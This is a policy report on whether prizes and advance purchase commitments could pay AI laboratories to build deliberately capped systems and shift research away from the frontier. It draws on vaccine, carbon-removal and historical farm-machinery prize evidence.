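# Paying for Deliberately Limited AI and Whether Buyers Can Steer Research

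## What would it mean to pay for deliberately limited AI?

A pull incentive is a payment that a funder promises to make only if somebody delivers a result. Governments and foundations have used pull incentives to obtain vaccines, private spacecraft and the removal of carbon dioxide from the air. A buyer could also promise money for AI systems that stay below a stated limit, hoping that the laboratories now competing to build the most capable general models would move some of their people and computers to limited systems. The most capable general models, together with the research that produces the next ones, make up the frontier. The scheme could backfire because the companies best placed to collect the money are already competing at the frontier.

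### Push funding and pull funding

Most research relies on push funding, typically a university grant. The funder pays in advance, and the researchers keep the money whatever the result. The Market Shaping Accelerator (2023), a University of Chicago project that promotes pull funding, says that push funding pays for inputs while pull funding rewards outputs, and that pull money generally isn't paid out until someone reaches the goal.

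Pull funding moves the risk of failure from the funder to whoever does the work, but it requires the funder to define success in advance. *Selecting Innovation Funding Mechanisms* (Clancy, Esche and colleagues, 2026), a guide for US policymakers, explains that if the target is vague, the funder can declare that finished work falls short and keep the money. Firms anticipate this and invest less. "Improve pandemic preparedness" is specific enough for a grant, but a prize needs a target more like a vaccine with at least 75% efficacy against two genera of coronavirus.

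Three forms of pull funding matter for AI. One is the inducement prize, a reward announced in advance for the first or best solution to a stated problem. The Ansari XPRIZE offered $10 million for the first private reusable spacecraft to reach an altitude of 100 kilometres twice within two weeks. The sponsor pays once and does not have to buy any spacecraft.

An advance market commitment is a binding promise to buy or subsidise a product that meets a specification, made before the product exists or is supplied at scale. The best-known one paid for pneumococcal vaccines. A current example is Frontier, a group of companies that buys carbon removal (the name has nothing to do with frontier AI). According to *$915M in new funding to drive carbon removal's next phase of growth* (2026), the new funding brought Frontier's total commitment to $1.8 billion. Its buyers include two frontier AI developers,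 Google and Anthropic. A promise to buy can take years to yield a product. By October 2026, according to Frontier's *Progress* page, it had signed contracts worth $679 million and received 91,837 tons of removal, about 5% of the tonnage under contract.

A guaranteed purchase is a contract to buy a set quantity at a set price, whether or not the buyer later wants it. Stanford Social Innovation Review's *Guaranteed Impact* describes a January 2013 deal in which Bayer cut the price of its contraceptive implant by 53%, to $8.50. In return, the Gates Foundation and other funders guaranteed orders for at least 27 million implants over six years and agreed to cover any shortfall. Three years in, demand was above forecast, and if that lasted the guarantee would cost the foundation nothing. The implant was old technology, and the funders got a lower price and more factory capacity but were not seeking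 research.

Advance market commitments and guaranteed purchases differ in who can be paid. *Invest in Results* explains that under an advance market commitment, funders buy from any firm whose product qualifies, rather than choosing a winner beforehand, and pay nothing if no product appears. Under a guaranteed purchase, the buyer names the supplier in advance. Real contracts mix the two. *U.S. government secures 100 million doses of Pfizer, BioNTech vaccine* (Lauerman, 2020) reported a $1.95 billion order placed with named companies for a vaccine that no regulator had yet approved, with payment due on delivery after approval. The distinction matters to some extent for AI because a buyer who signs with a named laboratory chooses which competitor gets the money.

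Harvard's Belfer Center recommends advance market commitments, a form of pull funding, for young markets in which the basic research is done, the technical milestones are well understood and enough firms compete. Kremer, Levin and Snyder, who helped design the pneumococcal scheme, intend pull money to supplement push money, not replace it (*Advance Market Commitments*, 2020). In all this work, the aim is to get more of something the market undersupplies. Clancy and colleagues catalogue 15 ways of funding innovation, all of which reward work done or results delivered. None pays a firm to leave something undone, which is half of what a buyer of limited AI would want.

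### What counts as a limit

In this report, a capped AI system is one that its developer deliberately holds below a stated limit on resources, scope or measured capability.

A resource limit caps inputs such as the number of parameters in the model or the computation used to train it. The usual unit of computation is the floating-point operation, a single addition or multiplication. In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025) estimates that training GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations. A buyer could set the limit at that number or at a tenth of it.

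A limit on scope restricts what the system may do, such as confining it to one domain or requiring a person's approval before it acts. A limit on measured capability caps the system's test results. For example, the buyer might accept a model only if it scores below a given mark on tests of hacking or long unsupervised software work.

A system can meet one of these limits and fail another. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that plays the board game Go at a superhuman level, is about as narrow as a system can be but would fail any ceiling on skill at Go. A small language model can meet a tight limit on resources and still discuss almost any subject. Limits on resources are also only an indirect way to limit ability, which is what most people worry about. A model can gain ability from extra computation during inference (when it runs, not when it trains), and a cap on training alone would not prevent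 this.

Whether a contract limits only the product or also the developer matters more for steering research than which limit the buyer chooses. A frontier laboratory could fulfil a contract for a small, narrow model, perhaps by distillation (training the small model on the outputs of a larger one), while its main research team carried on as before. To affect the main team's work, the buyer would need a firm-wide restriction, a term that limits everything the supplier develops, and a company whose business is frontier AI would want a great deal of money to sign one.

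### Aguirre's case for Tool AI

Paying for deliberately limited AI makes sense only if limited systems are useful. Aguirre makes the fullest argument that they would be very useful. He wants governments to prohibit the most dangerous systems and industry to build what he calls Tool AI instead.

Aguirre sorts AI systems by three properties: autonomy (independence of action), generality (breadth of scope and adaptability) and intelligence (competence at cognitive tasks). The initials spell AGI, usually short for artificial general intelligence, and he defines full AGI as the combination of all three at or above the level of top human experts. He thinks the danger comes from combining the properties, so he worries least about systems strong in only one, such as a bot that bids in auctions (autonomous), a small language model (general) or AlphaGo (intelligent). Systems with two properties are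 more useful and riskier. A very capable general model that only answers questions is one example, and Aguirre accepts that such systems need serious effort to manage. He would prohibit only systems that combine all three properties, and anything beyond them.

Tool AI is a broad category, and much of it is powerful. In *Engineering the future*, a chapter of Keep The Future Human, Aguirre gives several reasons to think it would be enough. People have barely begun to use the systems that exist. Many of the most impressive ones, such as those that recognise speech or predict scientific results, are narrow and need comparatively little computation. For jobs that need breadth as well as skill, engineers can combine several limited components into a system whose workings people can follow. And science already has human experts, who would gain a lot from better tools without being replaced. Aguirre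 concedes that cures would come more slowly and calls this a real drawback. But if full AGI does have some unique benefit, humanity can still get it later, whereas a catastrophe would be permanent.

Aguirre also predicts that once developers could no longer make models ever bigger, they would put their resources into making smaller ones better, more varied and more specialised. A buyer of capped systems would like to cause a very similar shift, but Aguirre's programme relies on legal caps on computation and on strict liability for developers of the most dangerous systems, with safe harbours (exemptions from that liability) for makers of limited ones. Those rules would keep laboratories from assigning their researchers to ever larger models instead. Payment alone would leave laboratories free to do so, so the prediction does not carry over to a scheme that relies only on purchases.

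### Do buyers want limited systems?

The best reason to doubt that demand for Tool AI could compete with the frontier is that buyers pay for capability. Aguirre's account of the race towards AGI supports this, since he says companies hope to capture a significant share of the world's economic output, about $100 trillion a year, by replacing human labour. Tool AI is designed to keep people closely involved and leave the key decisions to them, so an employer who buys it still pays most of the wages that a system able to do the whole job would save.

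One per cent of that output is $1 trillion a year, more than 500 times Frontier's entire multi-year commitment. A buyer would not have to match the whole prize, because redirecting some research takes less money than redirecting all of it. But a laboratory that believes in the prize will treat a commitment of ordinary size as a side business.

Despite this objection, Aguirre's argument still holds as a claim about what is good for people. Limited tools may well be enough to bring better medicine and faster science. He says less about the separate question of whether customers will pay as much for those tools as for a replacement worker.

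Aguirre observes that many companies already build such tools, and he expects Tool AI to be an enormous industry. If he is right, a subsidy may pay for products that firms would have made anyway. If he is wrong, the subsidy has to cover the difference between what a limited system earns and what an unlimited one would. Subsidies are probably most promising for systems with large public benefits and poor commercial returns, which is where pull funding has usually worked, with vaccines for poor countries as the model case. A controllable medical system with a proven off-switch might qualify, but an office assistant would not.

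### The 2026 proposals pay for safety results

Interest in pull funding for AI grew in 2026, as people who fund AI safety (research on keeping AI systems from causing serious harm) began to expect far more money than grantmakers could review. In *AI safety prizes*, a July 2026 post, Oscar Delaney looked for targets in the field that a funder could state clearly enough to pay for. Delaney was most hopeful about hardware and software that verify how computers are used, and pessimistic about writing a technical specification for a solution to alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what their developers intend. Clancy and colleagues use AI safety as their example of the same difficulty, since a policymaker can know that the risk exists but be unable to specify a verifiably safe system.

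Other essays that year proposed more funding on the same principle: a prize of $100 million or more for meeting a hard safety target, a commitment to top up the price of auditing and interpretability tools, and a fund of billions of dollars for outcomes that experts would value individually. All of these reward safety results, so a laboratory could qualify for any of them even with the most powerful model in the world.

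Two of Delaney's suggestions come closer to paying for deliberately limited AI. One is an advance market commitment for devices that would convert data centres to inference only, so that their chips could run existing models but not train new ones. Buyers would be paying for a limit, but on hardware rather than on a model. The other is a contest to build a supervisor that catches a stronger model's malicious actions, using a weak model and a fixed budget of computation. The rules limit what contestants can use, but the prize goes to whoever gets the best performance within those limits.

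The Future of Life Institute (2024), a non-profit that Aguirre co-founded, has funded something close to Tool AI. It gave $240,000 in grants to 16 projects that apply AI to specific problems, which is push funding on a very small scale. As of December 2026, no proposal or programme appears to promise payment for AI systems on condition that they stay below a capability limit, so the case for one has to rest on evidence from other fields.

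Delaney warns that a big prize may distort a field by drawing people away from more important work. Someone who wants less frontier research would be counting on that distortion.

### Redirection, expansion and the four conditions

Suppose a commitment to pay for limited AI succeeds in increasing research on limited systems. The effect is redirection if the increase comes from a reduction in other research and expansion if no other research falls, but the buyer receives the same product in both cases.

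Take a laboratory with 80 researchers on frontier models and 20 on limited ones, and suppose that a commitment raises the 20 to 30. If the extra ten come from the frontier team, 70 remain there and the redirection is complete. If the laboratory hires ten new people, the frontier team still has 80. And if the contract is profitable enough to pay for five more frontier researchers as well, that team grows to 85. With F for frontier research, L for research on limited systems and Δ for the change that the payment causes, the redirected share is

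r = −ΔF / ΔL

which gives 1, 0 and −0.5 in the three cases. The changes have to be measured against what would have happened without the payment. Frontier research that is growing fast anyway could go on growing under a successful commitment, only more slowly, and an observer who looked for an outright fall would miss the effect.

The idea can work only if four conditions all hold. First, the buyer must be able to specify the limit and check that it has been met, so that payment can depend on it. Clancy and colleagues treat a verifiable target as a requirement for advance market commitments and for prizes with a fixed technical goal.

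The money must then lead to more research on limited systems than firms would have done without it. Clancy and colleagues warn that a prize adds little where other funding already supports plenty of work, and that public money may be unnecessary where commercial returns are high. This is a real concern here because companies already sell small and specialised models.

That additional research must displace frontier work, so that r is clearly above zero. One way this can happen is crowding out, where the new activity uses money, people or equipment that the frontier would otherwise have had. This happens only if those resources are scarce and the laboratory chooses to take them from its frontier team rather than from elsewhere.

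Finally, the payment must not strengthen frontier developers, whether through profit, data, customers or reputation. Pull funding makes this harder because the money arrives only after delivery. As Clancy and colleagues point out, competitors have to finance years of work themselves, and capable groups without patient investors drop out. In AI, the groups that can best afford to wait include the frontier laboratories. If a commitment produced only expansion, the buyer would own some useful tools but would have wasted the part of the budget meant to slow the frontier. A commitment that enriched the leading developers could make the frontier move faster than if the buyer had paid for nothing.

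## How do advance purchase commitments work, and what did they achieve?

A company that develops a vaccine for poor countries has to spend most of its money on research, trials and a factory before it sells any doses, and it can't get that money back if no sale follows. It negotiates a price with an aid agency or a health ministry only after spending the money. The buyer knows that the company would rather accept slightly more than the cost of making one more dose than leave its factory idle, so it can bargain the price down almost to that cost. A company that expects this builds a smaller factory or never starts the research. Economists call this the hold-up problem. It also hurts the buyer, who would have paid a good price to get the vaccine developed but has no reason to pay it once the vaccine exists.

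An advance market commitment deals with hold-up by making the buyer promise the money first. The amount depends on what it takes to get a company to invest. Let C be the cost of the research and the factory, p the chance that the research succeeds, and M the margin, meaning all the revenue from sales minus the cost of making the doses. A company that cares only about expected profit invests if

p × M ≥ C

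A vaccine that costs $300 million to develop and has a 25% chance of success (the numbers are invented) needs a margin above production cost of at least $300 million / 0.25 = $1.2 billion, or $3 a dose on 400 million doses. If the company expects the buyer to bargain the margin down to $600 million, it would make $150 million on average after spending $300 million, so it doesn't develop the vaccine. Three in four such companies lose everything they spent, which is why one that succeeds has to be promised four times its development costs, even though that looks like a windfall afterwards.

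### Products close to completion and products far from it

*Designing Advance Market Commitments for New Vaccines* (Kremer, Levin and Snyder, 2020) turned this reasoning into the first formal model of advance market commitments. The model has a company, a donor, and a poor country that can't pay for vaccines. The company invests first and then bargains with the donor over the gains from trade, with a share b going to the company and the rest to the donor. The main finding is that the best kind of contract for a product close to completion differs a lot from the best kind for one that nobody has invented yet.

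When a product is close to completion, the research is done and the company only has to decide how large a factory to build. Let P(Q) be what the donor would pay for the last dose when the company supplies Q doses a year. Let c be the cost of producing a dose and k the cost of the factory capacity needed to produce it. A donor who owned the company would expand the factory until P(Q) = c + k. An independent company pays all of k but keeps only the share b of the gains, so it stops expanding earlier, when P(Q) = c + k/b.

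Suppose the donor values the first dose at $11, and the value per dose falls by 5 cents with each further million doses. Production costs $2 a dose, capacity costs $3 a dose, and the company gets half the gains. A factory making 120 million doses a year would maximize their combined gains, but because of hold-up, the company builds one for 60 million.

In the original design for an advance market commitment, donors put a fixed fund in escrow (an account reserved for this purpose) and pay a subsidy on every dose until the fund runs out. This design achieves nothing when there is a single supplier of a nearly finished product. A supplier with a small factory still collects the whole fund, only more slowly, and the interest earned in escrow makes up for the delay.

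Kremer and colleagues analyse two repairs. A supply commitment ties the company's share of the fund to the quantity it promises, so that a company promising 40% of the target can collect at most 40% of the money. A forcing contract pays only if the company supplies a specified quantity, and otherwise pays nothing. With the invented numbers above, their equations give these results:

| Contract | Doses a year | Subsidy, as a yearly sum |
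|---|---|---|
| No commitment | 60 million | none |
| Fixed fund, paid per dose until it runs out | 60 million | any amount, with no effect |
| Supply commitment | 80 million | $80 million |
| Forcing contract | 120 million | $90 million |

The forcing contract buys 50% more doses than the supply commitment for slightly more money, but the donor has to know the company's costs to write it. A donor who guesses too low gets no supplier, and one who guesses too high overpays. Kremer and colleagues recall that the pneumococcal scheme's expert group could not narrow the range of plausible production costs very much, even after many interviews with industry.

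With a distant product, most of the research is still to come, and the size of the fund matters more than its design. The fixed fund that did nothing for factory capacity can now persuade a company to start research. The company starts if the research costs no more than the profit it would expect anyway plus its share b of the fund. If the research costs $300 million, the expected profit is $100 million and b is one half, the fund has to hold $400 million. That is twice the gap, because the company expects to lose half the fund in the bargaining. The model treats success as certain. With a 25% chance of success, the same calculation gives a fund of $2.2 billion.

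Distant products are also harder to specify. A company might meet every written requirement with something that nobody wants to use. The donor can't be relied on to refuse it, because the money is already locked in escrow and both sides would gain if the donor bought the useless product and they split the fund. Kremer and colleagues solve this by requiring a small copayment, which they call a "kill switch", from the country that will use the vaccine. A government that has to pay even a few cents a dose will not order a worthless vaccine, and without an order the company gets no subsidy.

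Committing to a product years before production has one advantage for the donor. The company doesn't yet know its costs any better than the donor does, so it can't use private knowledge to get a higher price. In some versions of the model, this saves the donor so much that a distant product costs less to support than one close to production, even though the donor must also cover research.

### Why the first test was not about malaria

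Gavi, an alliance of governments, foundations and vaccine makers that supplies vaccines to poor countries, ran the first large test. Early interest was in malaria, but a malaria vaccine was still a long way off. Snyder, Begor and Berndt explain in *Economic Perspectives On The Advance Market Commitment For Pneumococcal Vaccines* that the planners turned to pneumococcus, a bacterium that causes pneumonia and meningitis, because it killed so many children and a programme could show results quickly. Wyeth already sold a vaccine against seven strains in rich countries. Two vaccines that covered more of the strains found in poor countries were in late development at Wyeth (which Pfizer later bought) and GlaxoSmithKline (GSK).

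Politics probably pushes most funders the same way. Kremer and colleagues, reviewing the pilot, point out that a firm with a nearly finished product has more reason to lobby than one with an early idea, and that politicians are reluctant to work for a success that comes after they leave office. They suggest launching several commitments together, so that some quick wins help sustain support for the distant targets.

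Because the pilot targeted pneumococcus, it mostly tested whether a commitment could get factories built and doses delivered. It could provide little evidence on whether promised money makes companies start research they otherwise wouldn't, which is what a buyer of capped AI systems would most like to know.

### The terms of the pilot

Five governments and the Gates Foundation pledged $1.5 billion in 2007. Gavi's *Advance Market Commitment for Pneumococcal Vaccines Annual Report* for 2019 lists the shares: $635 million from Italy, $485 million from the United Kingdom, $200 million from Canada, $80 million from Russia, and $50 million each from Norway and the foundation. The World Bank held the money and agreed to pay even if a donor paid late or defaulted, so suppliers had good reason to trust the pledge.

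The scheme opened in 2009 with a target of 200 million doses a year. The expert group had persuaded Gavi to replace the fixed fund with a supply commitment, so a company that promised 15% of the target for ten years could collect 15% of the fund. The company received $7.00 a dose at first, of which the fund paid $3.50. Once its share of the fund ran out, it had to keep supplying doses for no more than $3.50 each, a ceiling called the tail price. The subsidy covered roughly the first 21% of the doses in each contract.

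Snyder and colleagues note that under Gavi's commitment, suppliers had to deliver up to the agreed quantity if countries asked for it, but the buyers could take less. To reduce the suppliers' risk, UNICEF, which did the purchasing, guaranteed to buy 20% of GSK's promised supply in the first year, 15% in the second and 10% in the third. The companies still bore most of the risk of low demand, unlike in the contraceptive implant deal.

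Gavi's *1st supply agreements* page records every contract:

| Signed | Supplier | Doses a year | Tail price at signing | Share of the fund |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2010 | GSK and Pfizer, each | 30 million | $3.50 | $225 million |
| December 2011 | GSK and Pfizer, each | 18 million | $3.50 | $135 million |
| July 2013 | GSK | 24 million | $3.40 | $180 million |
| July 2013 | Pfizer | 26 million | $3.40 | $195 million |
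| April 2018 | Pfizer | 19 million | $2.95 | $142.5 million |
| June 2020 | Serum Institute of India | 10 million | $2.00 | $75 million |

The older contracts became cheaper too. By 2019 Pfizer charged $2.90 a dose for its four-dose vials, and GSK had come down to $3.05.

Snyder and colleagues simulated the effect of the supply commitment. In their model, a single supplier delivers the full 200 million doses a year if its share of the fund is capped, and 55 million if it isn't. Without a cap, two competing suppliers deliver 187 million and three deliver 200 million, so enough competition could have made up for a bad design. In the later formal model, however, a fixed fund adds nothing to capacity, no matter how many suppliers there are, as long as they would use all their capacity anyway. The results differ because the models treat competition differently, but in both models the supply commitment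 is the better design when only one or two firms can supply, as was the case here.

### What the pilot delivered

Purchases rose from 7 million doses in 2010 to 161 million in 2019. By then 60 of the 73 eligible countries had introduced the vaccine. Gavi counted 184 million immunised children by the end of 2018 and projected 225 million by the end of 2019. Coverage across the 73 countries was only 48% in 2018, largely because India, by far the most populous, started in 2017 and only in five states.

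The $1.5 billion fund covered the smaller part of the cost. Through 2019, 905 million doses had cost $4.23 billion, of which $1.24 billion came from the fund and $2.99 billion from Gavi's ordinary budget. A subsidy of this kind supplements a purchasing programme that someone else has to keep funding.

Three vaccines eventually qualified: GSK's, which covers ten strains, Pfizer's, which covers thirteen, and one from the Serum Institute of India. The GSK and Pfizer vaccines were well advanced before anyone pledged money. The third qualified only in December 2019, and the Serum Institute says it grew out of a collaboration with the non-profit PATH that began more than a decade earlier and was funded by the Gates Foundation from the start. The pull money may still have helped, since Gavi held back part of the fund to attract later entrants, but nobody can separate its effect from that of the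 Gates Foundation's push funding.

Kremer and colleagues say that the vaccines saved an estimated 700,000 lives. The figure probably comes from a projection in Gavi's annual reports. The Vaccine Impact Modelling Consortium, a research group with a secretariat at Imperial College London, estimated the effect of vaccination in the 73 countries, and Gavi reported from forecasts made in late 2018 that the pneumococcal vaccine would prevent more than 700,000 child deaths by 2020. This is a modelled estimate of the vaccine's total effect, regardless of who paid for it or on what terms, so it doesn't show how many deaths the commitment itself prevented.

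A newer model gives a smaller estimate. *Expanding use of pneumococcal conjugate vaccines could save 700,000 children*, from the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine, also reports almost 700,000 lives saved, but that figure covers 112 countries and the whole period from the vaccine's introduction to 2030. Chen (2024), who led the study, cites an estimate of 318,000 child deaths from pneumococcus in 2015. When donors made their pledges, the World Health Organization put the yearly toll above 700,000.

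### The missing comparison group

Kremer and colleagues accept that they have no valid counterfactual, since no group of similar countries went without the commitment. Without it, the vaccines might have arrived at about the same time, or later, or at a different price, and donors might have put more into push funding.

As a substitute, they use the rotavirus vaccine, which Gavi bought over much the same years without an advance market commitment. For each year after a vaccine's first introduction anywhere, they divide coverage in Gavi's countries by coverage worldwide. This ratio reached 1 almost five years sooner for the pneumococcal vaccine than for the rotavirus vaccine. If the pneumococcal vaccine had spread at the rotavirus vaccine's pace, 67 million fewer infants would have received it. At three doses per infant and 0.063 years of healthy life saved per dose, over 12 million years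 of healthy life would have been lost.

The comparison is useful but imperfect, because the two vaccines differed in more than the contract. Pneumococcus killed more people, so governments may have wanted that vaccine more. Rotavirus vaccine also had worse shortages, perhaps because the commitment prevented shortages of pneumococcal vaccine, or perhaps only because rotavirus vaccine makers had unrelated problems. The health gain per dose comes from a 2011 study, and pneumococcal disease had been declining in poor countries for two decades before the scheme began, so 12 million may be too high. On the other hand, the calculation starts when each vaccine became available, so it leaves out any benefit from earlier development. Kremer and colleagues expect a comparison with the vaccine against human papillomavirus (HPV), which causes cervical cancer, to show an even larger gap, but that vaccine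 is given to older children, which alone would slow its rollout.

Gavi commissioned a final evaluation that compared the pilot with three other vaccines and drew on interviews with 71 experts. The evaluators found no evidence that the scheme sped up research on the products already in development. They credited it with increasing supply and with new multi-dose vials that made each dose cheaper. They thought it had probably also led to higher coverage than other vaccines achieved, but that demand might well have been high without it.

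Kremer and colleagues also argue that the vaccine saved a year of healthy life for $83 at the initial prices, so the commitment would have been worthwhile even if there was only a small chance that it had brought adoption forward. For a health donor, this is a fairly strong reply. It is much weaker as an argument for pull incentives, because the same reasoning would support almost any scheme attached to a vaccine this good.

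### Did the donors pay too much?

The medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF) criticized the pilot in June 2020, when Gavi was about to reuse the model for Covid-19. MSF's *Analysis and Critique of the Advance Market Commitment (AMC)* (2020) argues that poor countries lacked the vaccine because of its price rather than a shortage of research. Pfizer and GSK, which already had the vaccine, received 82% of the fund, and the Serum Institute received 5%. The companies did not disclose their costs, so the negotiators could not tell how low a price they would have accepted. Pfizer and GSK lowered their prices by only about 15% over ten years. Supply also fell short by up to 29 million doses between 2012 and 2014. The shortages delayed the vaccine's introduction in 23 countries, and by MSF's figures an estimated 26 million children were born without access to it.

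Kremer and colleagues answer that the price should be judged against the lowest one at which a firm would take part, not against the cost of making a dose. That lowest price could be well above production cost, because the firm has to build capacity and may fear that richer countries will demand the same discount. Paying too little can leave children without a vaccine, which is a greater harm than the money wasted by paying a little too much. They calculate that a price of $2.00 would be better than $3.50 only if the chance of the firms refusing it were below 1.5%, assuming the money saved could buy a year of healthy life elsewhere for $1,638 (average income per person in Gavi's countries, and a standard threshold for a very good health programme).

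That answer depends heavily on what else the donors could have bought. If the savings could buy a healthy year for $150, the acceptable risk rises to about 25%, and bargaining harder looks sensible. Kremer and colleagues concede that at least one of the two firms would probably have taken part for less, since both stayed when prices fell to about $2.90. So MSF is probably right that the donors overpaid, though Kremer and colleagues are right that nobody could have known by how much. Gavi's evaluators agree with MSF that price competition was weak and that the early shortages were serious.

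An AI buyer would face the same bargaining problem with less information. A vaccine buyer can at least study a factory to estimate costs, but a laboratory's cost of making a capped system depends on how much of the work its frontier team has already done, which only the laboratory knows.

### Covid-19 contracts

In 2020 governments signed much larger contracts for vaccines not yet approved. The US order with Pfizer and BioNTech resembles the forcing contract in the formal model, because payment depended on approval or emergency authorisation. The government also held an option to buy millions more doses. Kremer and colleagues think the design was sound, because much of the investment had yet to be made when the parties signed. Gavi's scheme, COVAX, started with $2 billion and offered manufacturers guaranteed volumes for poorer countries before their vaccines were approved.

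The contracts in the US programme, Operation Warp Speed, varied widely, and some combined push and pull money. Moderna, for example, received government money for its trials in advance as well as an order for doses. Vaccines arrived within a year, but the purchase contracts were only partly responsible. Companies could also expect enormous sales in rich countries, regulators worked unusually fast, and the science behind the leading vaccines was years old. The main obstacles were testing and manufacturing, so Covid-19, like the pneumococcal pilot, is better evidence about getting a nearly feasible product made quickly than about starting research on a distant one.

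### Carbon removal, where the product was immature

Frontier is closer to the original idea because it promised to buy something that barely existed. ESG Today's *Frontier Raises Over $900 Million for Carbon Removal Investments* reports that Stripe, Alphabet, Shopify, Meta and McKinsey started it in 2022 with $925 million. By Frontier's count, about a dozen companies were then trying to remove carbon dioxide permanently, and no outside registry could certify the removals.

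Frontier had to mix types of funding because the product was immature. It offers small, early teams between $250,000 and $1.5 million, either as research grants or as purchases paid in full before delivery. Both are push funding in practice. More mature suppliers can get contracts of $10 million to $50 million. These pay an agreed price for each ton only when the supplier delivers it, so a company with no plant and no savings could not survive on such a contract alone.

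Deliveries have grown quickly from a very low base. Frontier's suppliers removed about 23,000 tons in 2025, roughly twice the previous year's total, and Frontier forecast more than 50,000 for 2026. Its October 2026 update shows 63,800 tons delivered since the previous November. The contracts average about $370 a ton, while Frontier hopes the various methods will eventually cost between $60 and $300.

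Carbon removal companies have delivered only about 2.5% of the tons they have sold across all buyers, according to a Latitude Media article on Frontier's $41 million contract with the start-up Arbor. Arbor's first commercial plant is due to open in 2028.

It is unclear how much of the growth Frontier caused. According to its 2024 update, Frontier was the first customer of 26 of the 33 companies from which it had bought in advance, and the first large buyer for 9 of its 11 delivery contracts. This is decent evidence that it reached firms before other buyers did, but weaker evidence that those firms would not have existed otherwise. Since 2022, more than 350 other companies have begun to buy carbon removal, almost four million tons in total, compared with about 1.8 million tons under contract with Frontier. Several governments have also passed laws that create demand. Frontier credits its early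 orders with opening up new methods, but no independent comparison tests this.

Frontier plans to concentrate its new money on 10 to 15 large bets, and only on those where governments or regulated markets could plausibly take over as buyers. A useful quantity of carbon removal would cost hundreds of billions of dollars a year, which companies will not pay voluntarily. A funder of capped AI would similarly need to identify who will keep buying after its commitment ends. If nobody will, a laboratory has little reason to build a permanent team around the product.

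### What would carry over to capped AI

The hold-up problem carries over only partly. A vaccine factory is expensive and has few other uses, so a buyer can exploit its owner. A trained model costs very little to copy, and the chips that run it can serve other customers the next day. In the formal model, a supply subsidy is not worth offering when capacity costs almost nothing, because hold-up then does little damage. Small models that companies already sell therefore have almost no hold-up problem for an advance market commitment to solve.

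The case for an advance commitment is stronger for capped systems that still need years of research and have few other customers, such as the controllable medical system with a proven off-switch. The research can cost a lot, and once the developer has spent the money, the buyer could exploit that by pushing down the price. Specifications are also weakest for these systems, so the copayment would be worth copying. If hospitals had to pay part of the price themselves, a developer could not collect the subsidy for a system that met the limit but helped no patients.

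The investment condition has to change as well when the buyer wants redirection. Return to the project that costs $300 million and succeeds one time in four, and suppose it needs a team that would otherwise earn the laboratory an expected $500 million, after costs, from frontier work. The laboratory moves the team only if

0.25 × M − $300 million ≥ $500 million

which requires a margin of $3.2 billion, where $1.2 billion was enough before. But if the laboratory can hire a second team at the same cost, $1.2 billion is still enough to get the capped system built, and the frontier team stays where it is. A buyer who sets the payment by the usual vaccine formula is thus likely to get expansion.

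The designers of the vaccine and carbon removal programmes did not have to worry about whether companies' spending was new or redirected from other projects, because none of them wanted less research on anything else. Around the time GSK prepared to join the pneumococcal scheme, it opened a $411 million factory in Singapore, and it made no difference to the donors whether that money came from another project. Gavi's evaluators examined research, supply, uptake and deaths from pneumococcal disease, while Frontier counts tons, companies and contracts. None of these measures gives the redirected share r, which could have been close to 1 or close to 0 without changing the results the funders reported.

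## Do prizes change what researchers work on?

Economists who study inducement prizes have looked for redirection, but they usually hope not to find it. If a prize for better ploughs only draws engineers away from work on reapers, the gain in ploughs is offset by a loss in reapers, so an ordinary sponsor wants the redirected share r to be close to 0. Someone who pays for capped AI to slow the frontier wants r to be close to 1, so a finding of low r, which prize enthusiasts welcome, can count against this scheme.

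There is little evidence on whether prizes change what researchers work on. Kudymowa, Tsai and Hird (2022) reviewed the literature for the research group Rethink Priorities in *How effective are prizes at spurring innovation?* and found only one study, on English farm machinery, that established a causal effect of inducement prizes on innovation.

### A century of prizes for farm machinery

From 1839 the Royal Agricultural Society of England offered cash and medals for new implements at its annual show. It announced a year ahead which kinds of machine it wanted and what it would award, and its engineers then tested the entries. *Inducement Prizes and Innovation* (Brunt, Lerner and Nicholas, 2011) matches 15,032 entries and 1,986 awards from the society's records for 1839 to 1939 with British patents. It tests whether a category of machinery attracted more entrants and more patents in years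 when it had more prizes.

| | Doubling the prize money | One more medal |
|---|---|---|
| Entrants, 1839–1939 | 7% more | 12% more |
| Patents, 1839–1939 | no clear effect | no clear effect |
| Patents, 1856–1872 | less than 1% more | 8% more |

The prizes drew competitors, but their cash value seems to have mattered little. Brunt and colleagues found that doubling the number of cash prizes, with the average value held constant, brought in 23% more entrants, while larger prizes were associated with slightly fewer. Challenge Works (2026), a body that runs prizes, gives the figure as 33% in its summary of the published version. The average cash award was about a third of the price of a single machine, so it could not have covered the cost of developing one. Winners probably wanted the society's approval, which they could advertise to farmers.

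Over the whole century, neither cash prizes nor medals had a statistically significant effect on the number of patents. The positive results come from 1856 to 1872, when the society rotated its prizes through three groups of machinery on a fixed three-year cycle. These are the best years to study because the society had set the cycle in advance and couldn't steer prizes towards whatever was already fashionable. In those years, an extra gold medal was associated with 12 to 16% more patents. Among patents whose owners later paid a £50 renewal fee, a rough sign that the invention was valuable, an extra medal of any kind was associated with an 18% increase and an extra gold medal with a 23% increase.

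Those last two estimates depend on whether the calculation also accounts for cash prizes. The society announced only 16 gold medals in all the years studied, so the gold medal results come from a small sample. It seems fair to conclude that prestige had more effect than money, but not to apply the percentages to another field.

### Did invention elsewhere fall?

Brunt and colleagues tested for redirection by following individual inventors over time. Of the 705 people who entered between 1856 and 1872, 454 entered more than once, and 95 of those moved to a different category of machinery. If prizes caused the moves, people should have switched more often when another category had prizes on offer. The regressions showed no clear sign of this, and in the only statistically significant result, more prize money was associated with less switching.

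Patents also rose among inventors who never entered the shows. For this group, a gold medal was associated with 36% more renewed patents. Brunt and colleagues suggest that even inventors with no interest in winning could learn from the list of prizes where farmers needed better machines.

The 2011 working paper concludes that redirection cannot explain the boost to innovation. The published version, *Inducement prizes and innovation* (Brunt, Lerner and Nicholas, 2012), is more cautious, and its abstract says that redirection can explain the boost "only partly". Challenge Works repeats the stronger claim in its review, but the later wording is safer to rely on. It implies that r is above 0 but does not indicate by how much.

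Even this result applies only to movement within farm machinery. The study sorts inventions into twelve categories, from ploughs to dairy equipment, and looks for people who move between them. An engineer who stopped improving looms to design a reaper would count as new activity rather than a switch. Few inventors switched, and although the estimates suggest more switching when the society offered medals, they are uncertain enough to be consistent with no effect. The test is therefore better at ruling out a large movement between categories than a small one.

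Inventors could also have saved an idea until their category's turn came. Brunt and colleagues accept that this may have inflated their results. An AI laboratory that already planned to release a small model could quite easily do the same, holding it back until a buyer offered to pay for it.

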